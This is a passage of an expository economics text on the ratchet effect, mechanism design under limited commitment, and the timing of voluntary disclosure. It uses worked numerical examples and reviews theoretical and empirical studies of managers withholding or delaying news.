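A landlord who could commit would announce a rent of 3 for both years. Half of all tenants would pay it, for an average of 1.5 per tenant each year, whereas a rent that everyone accepts brings in only 1. The landlord's total is $1.5(1+\delta)$, or 2.25 when $\delta=0.5$. Laffont and Tirole use a model of regulation to explain why no other plan does better in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (1985, published in a journal in 1988). A two-year plan has the same effect as a one-year lottery between its first-year and second-year terms, so it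 can't beat the best one-year terms offered twice.

Without commitment, this plan fails. If only high-value tenants rent in the first year, the landlord concludes that anyone who declined has a value of 1, and lowers the rent to 1. A high-value tenant who sees this coming can decline as well and gain 2 in the second year. A tenant who has revealed a value of 3 pays 3 in the second year and gains nothing. High-value tenants will therefore reveal themselves at a first-year rent of $p$ only if $3-p\ge 2\delta$, which means that

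$$p\le 3-2\delta.$$

At the highest such rent, high-value tenants pay $3-2\delta$ in the first year and 3 in the second, while the others pay only 1, in the second year. The landlord's average revenue is $\tfrac12(3-2\delta+3\delta)+\tfrac12\delta=1.5+\delta$. The landlord could also rent to everyone at 1 in the first year, learning nothing, and then charge 3 in the second, which brings in $1+1.5\delta$.

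| $\delta$ | First-year rent that separates | Revenue with commitment | Separating plan | Renting to all at 1, then charging 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 1.875 | 1.75 | 1.375 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.0 | 1.75 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.85 | 2.4 | 2.35 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

At $\delta=1$, the rent has dropped to 1, and both types are indifferent between accepting and refusing it. They separate only if high-value tenants happen to accept and low-value tenants refuse. If the second lease is longer than the first, so that $\delta$ is above 1, separation is impossible. The landlord would have to charge less than 1 to get high-value tenants to accept, and low-value tenants would take the cheap first year and leave.

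The landlord loses $\delta/2$, which is less than the tenants gain. High-value tenants gain $2\delta$ each, or $\delta$ on average across all tenants. Half of that gain comes from the landlord, and half comes from second-year use of the workshop by low-value tenants, who would never have rented it at 3.

A two-year lease doesn't solve the problem if the parties can agree to change it. Once a tenant has declined to pay 3 in the first year, the landlord and a low-value tenant would both rather cancel the lease and trade at a lower rent, and high-value tenants know this. *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* describes the same difficulty between a firm and its insurer. The original contract keeps the firm honest by specifying inefficiently low employment later. But the firm's first choice reveals its situation, and both parties then want to remove the inefficiency.

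### Planners, regulators and many types

The first models of the ratchet effect without commitment concerned Soviet-style planning, where managers underproduced because they feared higher targets. In Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole's *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (1983, published in a journal in 1985), a planner pays a bonus per unit of output to a firm of high or low productivity, and revises the scheme after one period. To look unproductive, a productive firm has to produce less and lose some of its bonus. It always pretends if this costs less than it would gain even if the planner learned nothing. It never pretends if this costs more than it would gain by convincing the planner completely, and it randomizes if the cost is in between.

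The same happens with the workshop if $\delta=0.5$ and the landlord asks for 2.5 in the first year. Declining costs a high-value tenant 0.5, and would gain them 1 if it convinced the landlord that their value was low. But if every high-value tenant declined, the landlord would learn nothing and charge 3. In equilibrium, half of them decline. A third of the tenants who decline then have a high value, so the landlord expects to earn 1 from either rent. The landlord charges the lower rent half the time, so a high-value tenant gains 0.5 on average from declining, the same amount it costs them.

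Freixas and colleagues also show that if a higher bonus makes pretending more expensive, the planner should set the first-period bonus at least as high as in a one-period relationship, because any extra pay helps the planner get information.

Laffont and Tirole reached a more negative result by allowing a continuum of types. In their model, a regulator reimburses a firm's observed cost and makes an additional payment, without knowing how efficient the firm is or how hard its managers work. No scheme the regulator can offer in the first period has an equilibrium that fully separates the types.

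The workshop shows how quickly separation becomes harder as types multiply. Suppose two neighbouring types have values that differ by $d$, and the landlord can offer each a different probability of getting the workshop in the first year. If reports are truthful, the higher type can gain $\delta d$ in the second year by passing for the lower one. An extra chance of getting the workshop is worth more to the higher type, by $d$ times the added probability. For both types to be honest, the higher one must therefore get the workshop with a probability at least $\delta$ greater. With $n$ types there are $n-1$ such steps between 0 and 1, so full separation requires

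$$(n-1)\,\delta\le 1.$$

Three types can separate only if $\delta$ is at most 0.5, and eleven only if it is at most 0.1. With a continuum of types, separation is impossible for any positive $\delta$. Laffont and Tirole's proof uses a similar comparison. A firm that imitates a slightly less efficient one loses almost nothing today, because a small departure from its best choice barely lowers its payoff, but its gain tomorrow is proportional to how much it understates its efficiency.

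### Tree planters who slowed down

Bellemare and Shearer (2014), in *Measuring Ratchet Effects within a Firm*, tested for the ratchet effect at a tree-planting company that pays by the tree. Normally a manager inspects each block of land, sets a rate and keeps to it until the block is finished. For the experiment, the manager chose pairs of blocks with matching terrain. On the control blocks, the planters worked at a fixed 16 cents a tree. On the others, the manager told them he hadn't had time to inspect the ground, so they would start at 16 cents and he would raise the rate, with back pay, if their output over the first two or three days fell short of the control block's. The planters didn't know they were in an experiment.

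Adjusted for weather and differences between planters, output was 19% lower without commitment. It fell by 265 trees a day, or about 15%, on a block scheduled for five days, and by 571 trees a day, or about 31% of the control average of 1,821, on a block scheduled for ten days (Bellemare and Shearer give the latter drop as 30% in one place and 39.6% in another). A longer block has the same effect as a larger $\delta$, since planters have more time to benefit from the better terms. The evidence from the short block is weaker because the drop in the raw averages, from 1,667 trees to 1,565, was not statistically significant.

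The manager then raised the rate to 20 cents. On the long block the planters recovered only to 1,649 trees a day, fewer than they had planted for 16 cents. Bellemare and Shearer suggest that the planters didn't want to reveal they had been holding back. The manager had told the planters exactly how to earn a raise, so the experiment may overstate how much people hold back when they have to guess what the designer will do with their results. But in a real-effort experiment, Cardella and Depew (*Output restriction and the ratchet effect*, 2018) also found strong evidence that workers restrict their output.

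The short block also illustrates a remedy that Ickes and Samuelson proposed in 1987. If a firm moves its workers between jobs, each worker's output affects terms that mostly apply to someone else, so workers have less reason to hold back.

### Truthful only some of the time

The revelation principle fails here because the designer can learn more from a truthful report than from the vaguer message it replaces, and a designer without commitment will use the extra information. A truthful direct mechanism in the first year therefore always fully separates the types.

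In the workshop example this does no harm if $\delta$ is below 1, but it does if high-value tenants are more common. Suppose three quarters of tenants have a value of 3, and $\delta=0.5$. With commitment, the landlord would earn 3.375. Under the separating plan, with a first-year rent of 2, the landlord earns $0.75\times2+0.5\,(0.75\times3+0.25\times1)=2.75$.

The landlord can do better with a first-year rent of 3 that five sixths of the high-value tenants pay. Those who decline are the other high-value tenants, who make up one eighth of all tenants, and the low-value tenants, who make up one quarter. A third of those who decline therefore have a high value, so the landlord earns as much by charging them 3 in the second year as by charging them 1. If it charges 3, high-value tenants gain nothing by declining and are willing to randomize between paying and declining in the first year. The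 landlord earns $0.625\times3=1.875$ in the first year and $0.5\times0.75\times3=1.125$ from the second, for a total of 3.0.

Bester and Strausz's version of the principle, in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle* (2001), allows for such behaviour. The designer still needs only to ask the agent for a type, and telling the truth is still one of the agent's best choices, but the agent may sometimes lie. The landlord can ask each tenant for their value and offer the workshop at 3 to those who answer "3", with high-value tenants telling the truth five times in six.

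The proof must show that the designer never needs more messages than there are types. Each message leaves the designer with a belief, and these beliefs must average to the original one. Suppose the landlord is initially 75% sure that the value is high, and three messages leave it 20%, 60% and 90% sure. The average of 60% and 90% is also 75%, so the tenants can drop the first message and use the other two in proportions that keep both beliefs unchanged. The landlord responds to each message as before, and every tenant still sends a message they were willing to send. The landlord's payoff can't change either. If changing how often each message is sent affected that payoff, a change in one direction or the other would raise it without making any tenant worse off, so the original equilibrium would not have been efficient.

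With a second agent, such a shift might help the designer while hurting that agent, so efficiency no longer rules it out. *Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle* (Evans and Reiche, 2007) discusses a counterexample that Bester and Strausz published in 2000. We can read it as a ministry choosing a number. Only an expert knows whether the ministry's ideal number is 0 or 2. The expert's own ideal is 0.5 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. A resident always wants 1. The ministry and the expert each lose the square of the distance between the chosen number and their ideal, and the resident loses ten times the square of the distance from 1.

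If the expert reveals the fact, the ministry loses nothing and the resident loses 10. If the expert reveals nothing, the ministry chooses 1 and loses 1, and the resident loses nothing. If the expert sends a third, vague message half the time, the ministry loses 0.5 and the resident loses 5 on average. No equilibrium with two messages leaves everyone at least as well off, even though the expert has only two types.

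Payments can fix this. The resident would gladly pay the ministry to stay ignorant, since their combined loss is 5.5 with the vague message and only 1 with silence. Evans and Reiche prove that payments agreed in advance restore the principle whenever only one agent has private information, but show that it fails again with two informed agents. In their example, one agent must stay partly vague because otherwise the designer won't take the actions that induce the other to be honest. The expected payoffs add up to 1.625 when the first agent has three messages, and always to less when it has two.

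### Controlling what the designer learns

Bester and Strausz assumed that the designer sees the agent's report. Doval and Skreta (2022), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, drop this assumption. In their construction, the agent reports a type confidentially to the mechanism, which then publishes a belief about the agent and an outcome that depends only on that belief. The designer sees the belief and the outcome but not the report. The designer can commit to the current period's mechanism but not to later ones.

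Doval and Skreta prove that mechanisms of this kind can reproduce every equilibrium outcome of a broad class of other mechanisms, with agents who always take part and tell the truth. The designer never needs to ask agents what they reported in earlier periods. Some equilibria require a public lottery to coordinate what happens next.

When three quarters of tenants have the high value, the mechanism randomizes instead of the tenants. A tenant who reports 3 gets the workshop at a rent of 3 with probability $5/6$, and the mechanism publishes that the value is certainly high. If that tenant doesn't get the workshop, or if a tenant reports 1, nobody rents and the mechanism publishes a probability of one third that the value is high. This belief is correct, and the landlord again earns 3.0 while tenants report truthfully.

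The designer's problem now has three constraints. The agent must be willing to take part and to report honestly, and the published beliefs must average to the original one. In the original example, where both values are equally likely, we can use them to check that no scheme beats the separating plan. Let $\mu$ be a published belief that the value is high, $q$ the probability of renting in the first year at that belief, and $\ell$ equal to 1 if the second-year rent will be 1 and to 0 if it will be 3. The landlord's revenue is $1.5\delta$ plus the average over the published beliefs of

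$$q\,(4\mu-1)-\delta\,(1-\mu)\,\ell.$$

Serving a high-value tenant in the first year adds 3. Serving a low-value tenant brings in 1 but costs 2, because high-value tenants can claim the same treatment and value it at 2 more. Charging a low second-year rent causes the same net loss of 1. Publishing beliefs of 0 and 1 gives an average of $(3-\delta)/2$, and leaving the belief at one half gives 1. When $\delta$ is below 1, the landlord earns less from any intermediate belief than from the corresponding mixture of 0 and 1. So 2.0 is the most the landlord can earn at $\delta=0.5$, even with a confidential mechanism.

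Confidentiality helps a seller who has one durable good and two periods in which to sell it. Skreta found in 2006 that posted prices were optimal among mechanisms in which the seller sees the buyer's report. Doval and Skreta show that if the report is hidden from the seller, the seller can earn more by combining posted prices with rationing.

For example, suppose the buyer's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and $\delta=0.9$. With commitment, the seller would charge 0.50 in both periods and earn 0.25. Without it, the best posted prices are about 0.47 and then 0.42, which bring in 0.2327. Suppose instead that the seller charges 0.42 at first, but a machine fills only 47% of orders, at random, and the seller can't see whether there was an order. If the good is still unsold, the buyer may well have a high value, so the seller is willing to charge 0.50 in the second period. Revenue is 0.2337.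 The improvement is tiny, and it depends entirely on the seller not knowing whether the buyer ordered. A seller who could see that there had been no order would cut the price to 0.21, and many buyers would then stop ordering in the first period.

An earlier version of the paper, Doval and Skreta (2018), connects this to a rationing scheme that Denicolò and Garella suggested in 1999. It finds that clearance sales can also be optimal within the class it studies. In a clearance sale, the seller offers a guaranteed purchase at one price and a chance of buying at a lower one. The approach also works when there is no last period, where Bester and Strausz's result doesn't apply. Doval and Skreta (2019) use it to solve such a problem in *Optimal mechanism for the sale of a durable good*.

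This works only if something can receive the agent's report and keep it from the designer. A landlord who runs the mechanism on their own computer may be tempted to look, just as Vickrey's seller was tempted to read the bids. The theorem also covers only one agent and requires both sides to see the published belief. If only the designer saw it, the designer would have private information too, and its choice of the next mechanism would reveal some of it. Doval and Skreta leave open which equilibria are then possible.

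Designers may also be able to choose how far to bind themselves. *Contracting with Escape Clauses* (2023) studies a principal who can offer fewer contracts than there are types of agent. Under specified circumstances, the agent can cancel the contract in exchange for a later offer. The agent then gets more suitable terms, but the prospect of a new offer brings back some of the inefficiency that a binding contract would avoid.

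## Why an informed agent waits or releases information in stages

Tenants who hide a high value are protecting themselves from the rent their landlord will set next year. An agent with hard evidence can have reasons to wait even when its audience sets no terms. Suppose a manager cares about the firm's share price at every date, and investors, who have made no commitments, always price the firm at their best estimate of its value. The manager can't take evidence back after publishing it, so they have to weigh today's price against the later prices that might follow if they stay silent.

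In the simplest case, a manager who can prove a value of 0.30 does best to stay silent until investors' estimate of a silent firm has dropped to 0.30, and then publish. For the earlier fast and slow firms, which wait one month and ten months on average for a test result, this happens after 1.7 months and 17 months. The difference comes from the average wait for a result, not from the managers' temperaments.

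Such a manager can decide correctly each day by comparing the evidence with what the price would be that day if the manager stayed silent. The manager needs to look ahead only when public news is expected, when the manager may learn something else, or when the value itself keeps changing.

### Waiting for public news

Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011), in *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, studied managers who know that public news about their market is due. A manager who publishes before the news arrives gives up the option to decide after seeing it. Good news may raise a silent firm's price above the value the manager could have proved, and the manager can still publish if the news is bad.

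Suppose a firm's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and its manager has proof of it with probability 0.5. The manager can publish the proof now or wait for an industry report, which will be good with probability $v$ for a firm of value $v$ and bad otherwise. The manager weighs the firm's price before the report and its price afterward equally. If no report were due, managers with proof of a value above 0.414 would publish, as in Dye's model.

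A manager with proof of 0.45 can publish and get a price of 0.45 in both periods. Staying silent brings 0.415 in the first period, a loss of 0.035. But there is a 45% chance that the report will be good and the price of a silent firm will rise to 0.60, a gain of 0.15. If the report is bad, the price of a silent firm drops to 0.27, so the manager publishes and gets 0.45. Waiting therefore gains 0.068 on average in the second period, about twice the first-period loss. A manager with proof of 0.476 is indifferent between publishing and waiting.

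Announcements then cluster after bad news. Every manager with proof of a value between 0.27 and 0.476 publishes at once if the report is bad, and none of them does if it is good. These managers run 15% of the firms that were still silent. The values they publish are all below the average of 0.5, and they publish them only because investors now assume something worse about silent firms.

A firm loses less by waiting as the news gets closer. If the period before the report counts a tenth as much as the period after it, the threshold in the example rises from 0.48 to 0.57. It can't exceed 0.60, because even a good report doesn't raise a silent firm above that level. When public news could be more favorable than any evidence a firm might have, every firm has a reason to wait, and Acharya and colleagues find that there can be an information blackout just before the news, when no firm volunteers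 information.

Their model also accounts for some patterns in share prices. In quiet periods, individual share prices tend to jump occasionally as firms volunteer good results. When bad public news arrives, many firms release their own poor results at the same time, so shares fall together more than they rise together. Consistent with this, empirical work that Acharya cites has found that earnings warnings cluster within industries and come sooner in poor markets, while good news does not cluster.

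A firm may also wait for news from another firm. Back, Carlin and colleagues, in *American Disclosure Options*, model firms with correlated values, each of which delays disclosure in the hope that its price will rise when another firm announces especially good news. If a firm announces only moderately good news, the others lose that hope and publish too. Back and colleagues report signs of this behaviour in the timing of earnings announcements.

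How managers respond to public news depends on the exact timing. Menon (2020), in *Voluntary Disclosures When There Is an Option to Delay Disclosure*, considers public news that arrives periodically and a manager whose chance of being informed doesn't depend on that news. In this setting, good public news makes managers who have evidence more likely to publish it at once, even though it also raises the threshold for disclosure. So a cluster of announcements after bad news is evidence that managers have the option to wait, but the lack of one is not strong evidence that they don't.

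### Two facts and two periods

A manager may also wait because more evidence could turn up. *Not Only What But also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2012; journal version 2014) extends Dye's model to two periods and two facts, such as a firm's domestic and foreign sales. At the start of each period, the manager learns each fact still unknown with probability $p$. The manager may then publish both facts, one or neither. Investors see what the manager publishes and when, but not when the manager learned it.

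Suppose that by the end of the second period the manager has published only the domestic figure. Guttman and colleagues prove that the price is at least as high if the manager published it in the second period as in the first, even though a manager who published early may seem less likely to be hiding something. This holds in every equilibrium that treats the two facts alike and in which a better figure brings a higher price. In the equilibrium they construct, later publication brings a strictly higher price for sufficiently good figures.

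The reason is that investors use the timing to infer something about the missing foreign figure. Suppose $p$ is one half and the domestic figure is 160, high enough that investors think the foreign figure is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150. Suppose also that a manager who knew only one figure in the first period would have published it if it was 50 or more.

1. If the domestic figure came out in the first period, the manager has since had two chances to learn the foreign one, and knows it with probability 3/4. Investors suspect that the manager knows it and finds it embarrassing. By the calculation for Dye's model, they estimate it at 83.
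2. If the domestic figure came out only in the second period, the manager can't have known the foreign figure in the first, because any figure of 50 or more would have been worth publishing then. The manager has had only one chance to learn it, and knows it with probability 1/2. Investors estimate it at 91.

Late publication thus partly clears the manager of suspicion, by showing that there was nothing worth publishing earlier.

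The effect is smaller if the first-period bar is higher. With a bar of 60, the manager might have known a foreign figure between 50 and 60 and kept quiet. This possibility lowers investors' estimate from 91 to 87, but they can still rule out that the manager knew a figure between 60 and 87 in the first period. Managers hiding such figures would have been worse than the average silent manager, so ruling them out raises the estimate. Guttman and colleagues show that the net effect is never negative. If the bar is 83 or more, there are no such figures to rule out, and the two estimates are equal.

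The same numbers show why a manager who knows everything at the outset may release it in stages. A manager might learn in the first period that domestic sales are 160 and foreign sales are 87. Once the manager publishes the domestic figure, investors estimate foreign sales at 91, because the manager has had only one chance to learn them. The manager therefore withholds the foreign figure, which is below that estimate. In the second period the estimate falls to 83, so the manager publishes the higher actual figure.

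A manager who knows only the domestic figure in the first period gains in two ways by holding it back. An excellent foreign figure may arrive, and the manager can then publish that one alone. If it doesn't, investors will interpret the domestic figure more favorably when it comes out later. In the meantime, however, the firm's price is lower because it has stayed silent. The manager will therefore publish a single figure early only if doing so raises the first-period price by a definite amount. In Dye's model, by contrast, publishing the weakest figure that anyone discloses gives the same price as staying silent.

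Managers who care most about the current price should therefore publish earliest. Guttman and colleagues mention likely takeover targets and firms about to issue shares or debt. They prove that an equilibrium with a simple disclosure threshold exists when the facts are normally distributed and $p$ is below 0.95. They think the limit on $p$ is a matter of tractability.

### Dated evidence about a changing state

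In these models the firm's value never changes, so evidence is as informative in the second period as in the first. An audit of a supplier's finances, however, becomes less informative to customers each month. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (Kolb and Zhou, 2026) analyses an agent who, at a random date, obtains a single piece of evidence about a state that keeps switching between good and bad. The agent always wants the audience to think the state is good, and discounts the future at a rate $r$. Neither side observes the state. A timestamp is a verifiable date showing when the evidence was produced.

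Let a good state turn bad at rate $\lambda_1$ and a bad one turn good at rate $\lambda_0$, and let $p^*=\lambda_0/(\lambda_0+\lambda_1)$ be the long-run share of time in the good state. Someone who sees a good result of age $a$, or a bad one, should believe that the state is now good with probability

$$G(a)=p^*+(1-p^*)\,e^{-(\lambda_0+\lambda_1)a}, \qquad B(a)=p^*-p^*\,e^{-(\lambda_0+\lambda_1)a}.$$

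Suppose a supplier's finances switch between sound and unsound at a rate of 0.5 a year in each direction, so $p^*$ is one half. Customers who see a fresh audit know for certain whether the supplier is sound. After a year, the probability that it is sound is 0.68 if the audit was good and 0.32 if it was bad. After three years, the probabilities are 0.52 and 0.48, so the result hardly matters.

With timestamps there is a unique equilibrium, in which the supplier publishes a good audit at once. If it waited six months, customers would see from the date that the audit was six months old, and would then believe the same thing as if it had been published immediately. Waiting would only lower the supplier's reputation during those six months.

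A supplier with a bad audit delays publishing it but eventually does. Silence hurts its reputation because customers know it would have published a good audit immediately, while the bad audit becomes less damaging as it ages. The supplier publishes when doing so would hurt its reputation as much as staying silent. Its reputation then recovers towards one half, because a supplier gets evidence only once, so customers no longer read anything into its silence.

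The length of the wait follows from the same kind of balance as in Dye's model. Suppose audits arrive at rate $\mu$ and customers initially think that the supplier is sound with probability one half. Once the first bad audits have started to come out, the silent suppliers are those with no audit, whom customers should rate at one half, and those with a bad audit younger than $a$. For every supplier without an audit today there were $e^{\mu u}$ of them $u$ years ago. A fraction $\mu$ of these per year got an audit, and half of the audits were bad. A supplier is indifferent about publishing at age $a$ if $B(a)$ equals the average among the silent, so

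$$\tfrac12-B(a)=\int_0^a \tfrac12\,\mu e^{\mu u}\,\big(B(a)-B(u)\big)\,du.$$

With one audit a year on average ($\mu=1$), the equation reduces to $a=1+e^{-a}$, so the wait is 1.28 years. For any other rate, the equation becomes $e^{\mu a}-\mu e^{a}=\mu-1$.

| Evidence rate per year | Age at which a bad audit comes out | Customers' belief in a silent supplier | Share of silent suppliers hiding a bad audit |
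|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.76 years | 0.41 | 41% |
| 1 | 1.28 years | 0.36 | 56% |
| 2 | 0.88 years | 0.29 | 71% |

Suppliers who get evidence sooner wait less time before publishing bad evidence, because customers judge their silence more harshly. Even so, a larger share of the silent ones are withholding evidence.

The supplier's patience doesn't affect how long it waits. It publishes as soon as doing so doesn't lower its standing, and from then on publishing is better at every later date, so it never has to weigh a present loss against a future gain. Audits that arrive later are held for less time if customers start out more optimistic than $p^*$, and for longer if they start out more pessimistic. When a bad state is permanent ($\lambda_0=0$), a bad audit never goes out of date, so no supplier publishes one.

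### Good evidence kept back to look fresh

Many documents carry no reliable date. Kolb and Zhou cite news media that reuse old photographs and sales teams that practice "sandbagging", holding back deals that are ready to close until a later reporting period. Customers who see a good but undated audit have to guess its age, and a supplier may be able to exploit this.

Suppose customers expect suppliers to publish good audits immediately, and so treat any good audit as fresh. The supplier's finances switch at 0.5 a year each way as before, but customers initially rate it at 0.8, and it discounts the future at 10% a year. If it gets a good audit at the start and holds it for 0.01 years (about four days), its reputation is 0.2 lower during that time, a loss of 0.002. When it does publish, customers believe that the audit is new, and rate the supplier about 0.005 higher than if it had published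 at once. That advantage fades at a rate of 1 a year and the supplier discounts it at 0.1, so it is worth $0.005/1.1$, or 0.0045. Waiting pays. In general it pays whenever the initial belief satisfies

$$p_0>\frac{\lambda_0+r}{\lambda_0+\lambda_1+r}.$$

With these switching rates, the threshold is 0.55 for a supplier with $r=0.1$ and 0.75 for one with $r=1$. Trusted suppliers are the ones who delay, because a supplier with a good reputation loses little by staying silent.

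Customers will come to expect this. Kolb and Zhou show that in any equilibrium with such a high initial belief, a stock of unpublished good evidence builds up early on and must eventually run out. Under a mild condition on what customers believe after a surprise, it must run out gradually. If every supplier holding a good audit published it on the same day, customers would know that many of the audits were old. A supplier who waited one more day could then pass its audit off as new.

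They solve in full the case where a bad state is permanent. Take a supplier whom customers initially rate at 0.95, with audits arriving at rate 2 a year, a good state turning bad at 0.5 a year, and $r=0.5$. The equilibrium has three phases:

- For a little under seven months the supplier publishes nothing. Customers' belief drifts from 0.95 down to 0.72, only because its finances may have deteriorated. By the end, the chance that it has a good audit in the drawer is 57%. Publishing it would raise the belief only to 0.84, since it might be several months old.
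- The supplier then publishes at a random time, at a rate that depends on the date but not on the age of the audit. The rate increases without limit, so the stock empties. Any audit that comes out is increasingly likely to be recent, and customers rate it more highly. This rising reward keeps the supplier willing to wait a little longer.
- Once the stock is gone, the supplier publishes any new good audit immediately.

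With the same rates, the first phase disappears if the initial belief is between 0.5 and 0.75, and suppliers never delay good evidence if it is 0.5 or below. Other equilibria exist, including one in which suppliers release their audits in order of age, so customers can work out the dates.

The lack of a date also hurts suppliers with bad audits, because they can't prove that their bad news is old. In the equilibria that Kolb and Zhou study, where the decision to publish doesn't depend on the age of the audit, publishing a bad one always lowers the supplier's reputation at first. Its only benefit is that customers stop holding later silence against the supplier. For any given date, a sufficiently impatient supplier will wait until after it to publish. Bad audits may then come out in bursts, as suppliers all wait for the same date, when the pool contains enough old results to limit the damage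 to their reputations. The cycle then starts again. There is also an equilibrium in which customers assume that any bad audit is brand new and an impatient supplier never publishes one.

None of this makes suppliers better off on average. Customers who correctly anticipate a supplier's strategy are right on average, so its expected reputation at each date is the same in every equilibrium, with or without timestamps. But in the three-phase equilibrium, customers get good evidence later, and bad evidence later or never. A rule requiring verifiable dates would therefore help the audience without making the agents worse off on average. This conclusion comes from a model with one piece of evidence per agent. Kolb and Zhou show that agents still hold back undated good evidence when there can be several pieces, at least if a bad state is permanent. Kolb and Zhou only conjecture that dates would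 eliminate this delay.

### Disclosing at once or never

Some evidence can be disclosed only when the agent receives it. *Disclosing a Random Walk* (Kremer, Schreiber and Skrzypacz, 2024) studies a firm whose value goes up or down at random each period. In each period the manager may learn the current value, and can publish it only in that period. The paper justifies this restriction by US securities law, which requires firms to disclose current material information promptly. A manager who published late would be proving that they had concealed it. Another example is a takeover offer that expires if the manager doesn't put it to the shareholders.

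Kremer and colleagues find that, except in the last period, such managers publish some news even though it lowers the share price below what it would be if they stayed silent. They do this because silence leaves investors more uncertain about the firm. That makes investors more suspicious if the managers are silent again, because the values the firm might be hiding include some very low ones. Risk aversion plays no part in this.

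Suppose investors who hear nothing think a firm is equally likely to be worth 70, 90 or 110, and so price it at 90. Its manager knows it is worth 90. In the next and final period, the value will rise or fall by 10, and the manager will have proof of the new value half the time. If the manager publishes now, investors will know that next period's value is either 80 or 100, and will price the firm at 86.7 if they hear nothing then. The manager can expect an average price of 90 next period. If the manager says nothing now, investors will have to allow for values as low as 60, and will price the firm at 84.4 if they again hear nothing. The manager can then expect an average of only 88.3. Publishing now leaves today's price unchanged and raises next period's expected price by 1.7, so the manager would publish even if it slightly lowered today's price.

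When agents must disclose evidence immediately or not at all, they release some bad news early, but the rest never comes out. Kremer and colleagues note that this result would fail if managers could publish outdated values later, because they might then hold back in the first period any value below the price the market sets when they stay silent. Kolb and Zhou's suppliers, who can wait, publish a dated bad audit only when it no longer lowers their standing.

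The two rules also lead to opposite predictions about managers who care more about the current price. In Guttman and colleagues' model, these managers publish more in the first period, because publishing early raises the current price but gives up later options. In Kremer and colleagues' model, they publish less, because a manager at the threshold who publishes lowers the current price for the sake of later ones.

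### Do firms sit on bad news?

Researchers, like investors, can't see what managers know or when they learned it, so Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, used share prices to test for delay. If managers let bad news build up to some threshold but leak or reveal good news immediately, an announcement of bad news should contain more new information and move the price further. They compared the market's reactions to good and bad news in dividend changes and managers' earnings forecasts, after removing the part of each share's return explained by general market movements. They found larger reactions to bad news and concluded that managers, on average, delay it.

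Prices might react more to bad news for other reasons, such as the bad news being more extreme than the good. According to NYCU's *The Effect of News*, a review of the paper, Kothari and colleagues tested four competing explanations before settling on delay. They also found that the difference in reactions shrank after Regulation Fair Disclosure, a US rule from 2000 that stops companies from tipping off selected investors and analysts. That fits their account, because good news had been leaking early through these tips.

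Lisa Hinson and fellow researchers dispute this last finding. In the University of Georgia's *Why CEOs delay sharing bad news*, Hinson explains that managers changed how they made forecasts at about the same time. More of them forecast a range, such as 2 to 6 cents a share, instead of a single figure, such as 4 cents, and more issued the next quarter's forecast together with the last quarter's results. Both changes can affect how far a share price moves on the day of a forecast. After accounting for them, the researchers concluded that the rule had little effect on how much managers delayed bad news relative to good.

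Another approach is to look at short sellers, who may also know the bad news. They borrow shares and sell them, betting that the price will fall. *Do managers disclose or withhold bad news?* uses the unexplained part of this short selling as a proxy for managers' private bad news. Where it was high, managers issued less bad news in their earnings guidance and regulatory filings, which suggests that they were withholding it. This approach avoids one objection to the earlier test because it doesn't depend on how strongly prices react to announcements. But it assumes that short sellers are right about what managers know, and they can bet against a firm for reasons its manager doesn't know about.

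The same study found more withholding where managers had stronger incentives to support the share price. This fits Kremer and colleagues' prediction about short-term managers better than Guttman and colleagues' prediction, though supporting the price isn't quite the same as caring more about the present than the future.

The risk of lawsuits discourages withholding, and firms withheld less where that risk was higher. IR Impact's *IR Papers* (2011) reports on research by Dain Donelson and others into firms that were going to miss analysts' forecasts. Those that waited until the last few weeks of the quarter to warn investors were 45 times more likely to face a shareholder lawsuit than those that warned in the first few weeks. Such a large ratio probably reflects more than delay, since a firm that gets into trouble late in the quarter can't warn early. Donelson acknowledges that the researchers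 couldn't observe when the companies got the bad news.

A late report can also bring good news. The UCLA Anderson Review cites research in which nearly 30% of the companies that unexpectedly delayed their quarterly results then reported better earnings than expected. Mark Kim, Spencer Pierce and Ira Yeung suggest that firms often use the extra time to make accounting adjustments that improve the reported figures. In that case the delay changes the evidence itself, which none of the models allows for.

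Price reactions also help distinguish the models. In the equilibria where firms wait for public news, release two facts in stages, or hold a dated bad result until it has aged, no firm publishes anything that leaves its price lower than silence would have at that moment. Kothari and colleagues, however, found that prices fell sharply when firms announced bad news. Such falls can occur when managers must publish at once or never, when undated bad evidence comes out in bursts, or when the law or the fear of a lawsuit deters managers from staying silent. The field evidence therefore supports the view that firms delay bad news, but gives weaker support to any one of the three reasons to wait.

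Fear of losing one's job may matter more than any other reason for delay. John Campbell reported in a seminar at Singapore Management University that managers who were promised a large enough payment if they were dismissed no longer delayed bad news relative to good news.

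## Deadlines and rewards for prompt disclosure

A promised payment on dismissal reduces what a manager loses by disclosing early. More generally, a designer that can commit can announce in advance how it will treat an agent who has not yet disclosed anything, and what the agent will get for disclosing at each possible date. Curello and Sinander (2025), in *Screening for breakthroughs*, work out the best such policy when the agent's secret is the date a better option became available. The date is random, and only the agent sees the option arrive. The agent can prove its arrival from then on, but prefers the old arrangement.

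For example, a manager may hide that a team member has acquired a skill another department needs. A firm may not disclose a process that would cut its emissions but raise its costs. An unemployed worker with a job offer may delay starting until the benefits run out.

### A specialist whom two teams could use

Suppose a manager's utility in any year is $u$, the share of a specialist's time that the manager's team gets. At first nobody else has a use for the specialist, so headquarters also gets $u$. Once she has learned a second skill, she is worth 1 if she works full-time in either of two teams and more if she divides her time. The most that headquarters can get while giving the manager $u$ is therefore

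$$F_0(u)=u \quad\text{before the breakthrough,}\qquad F_1(u)=1+5u(1-u)\quad\text{after it.}$$

Curello and Sinander call these curves utility possibility frontiers. Headquarters would like to set $u$ at 1 before the breakthrough and at 0.5 after it, so the manager would rather say nothing. If headquarters' preferred arrangement after the breakthrough were at least as good for the manager as the one before it, the manager would disclose without any special reward.

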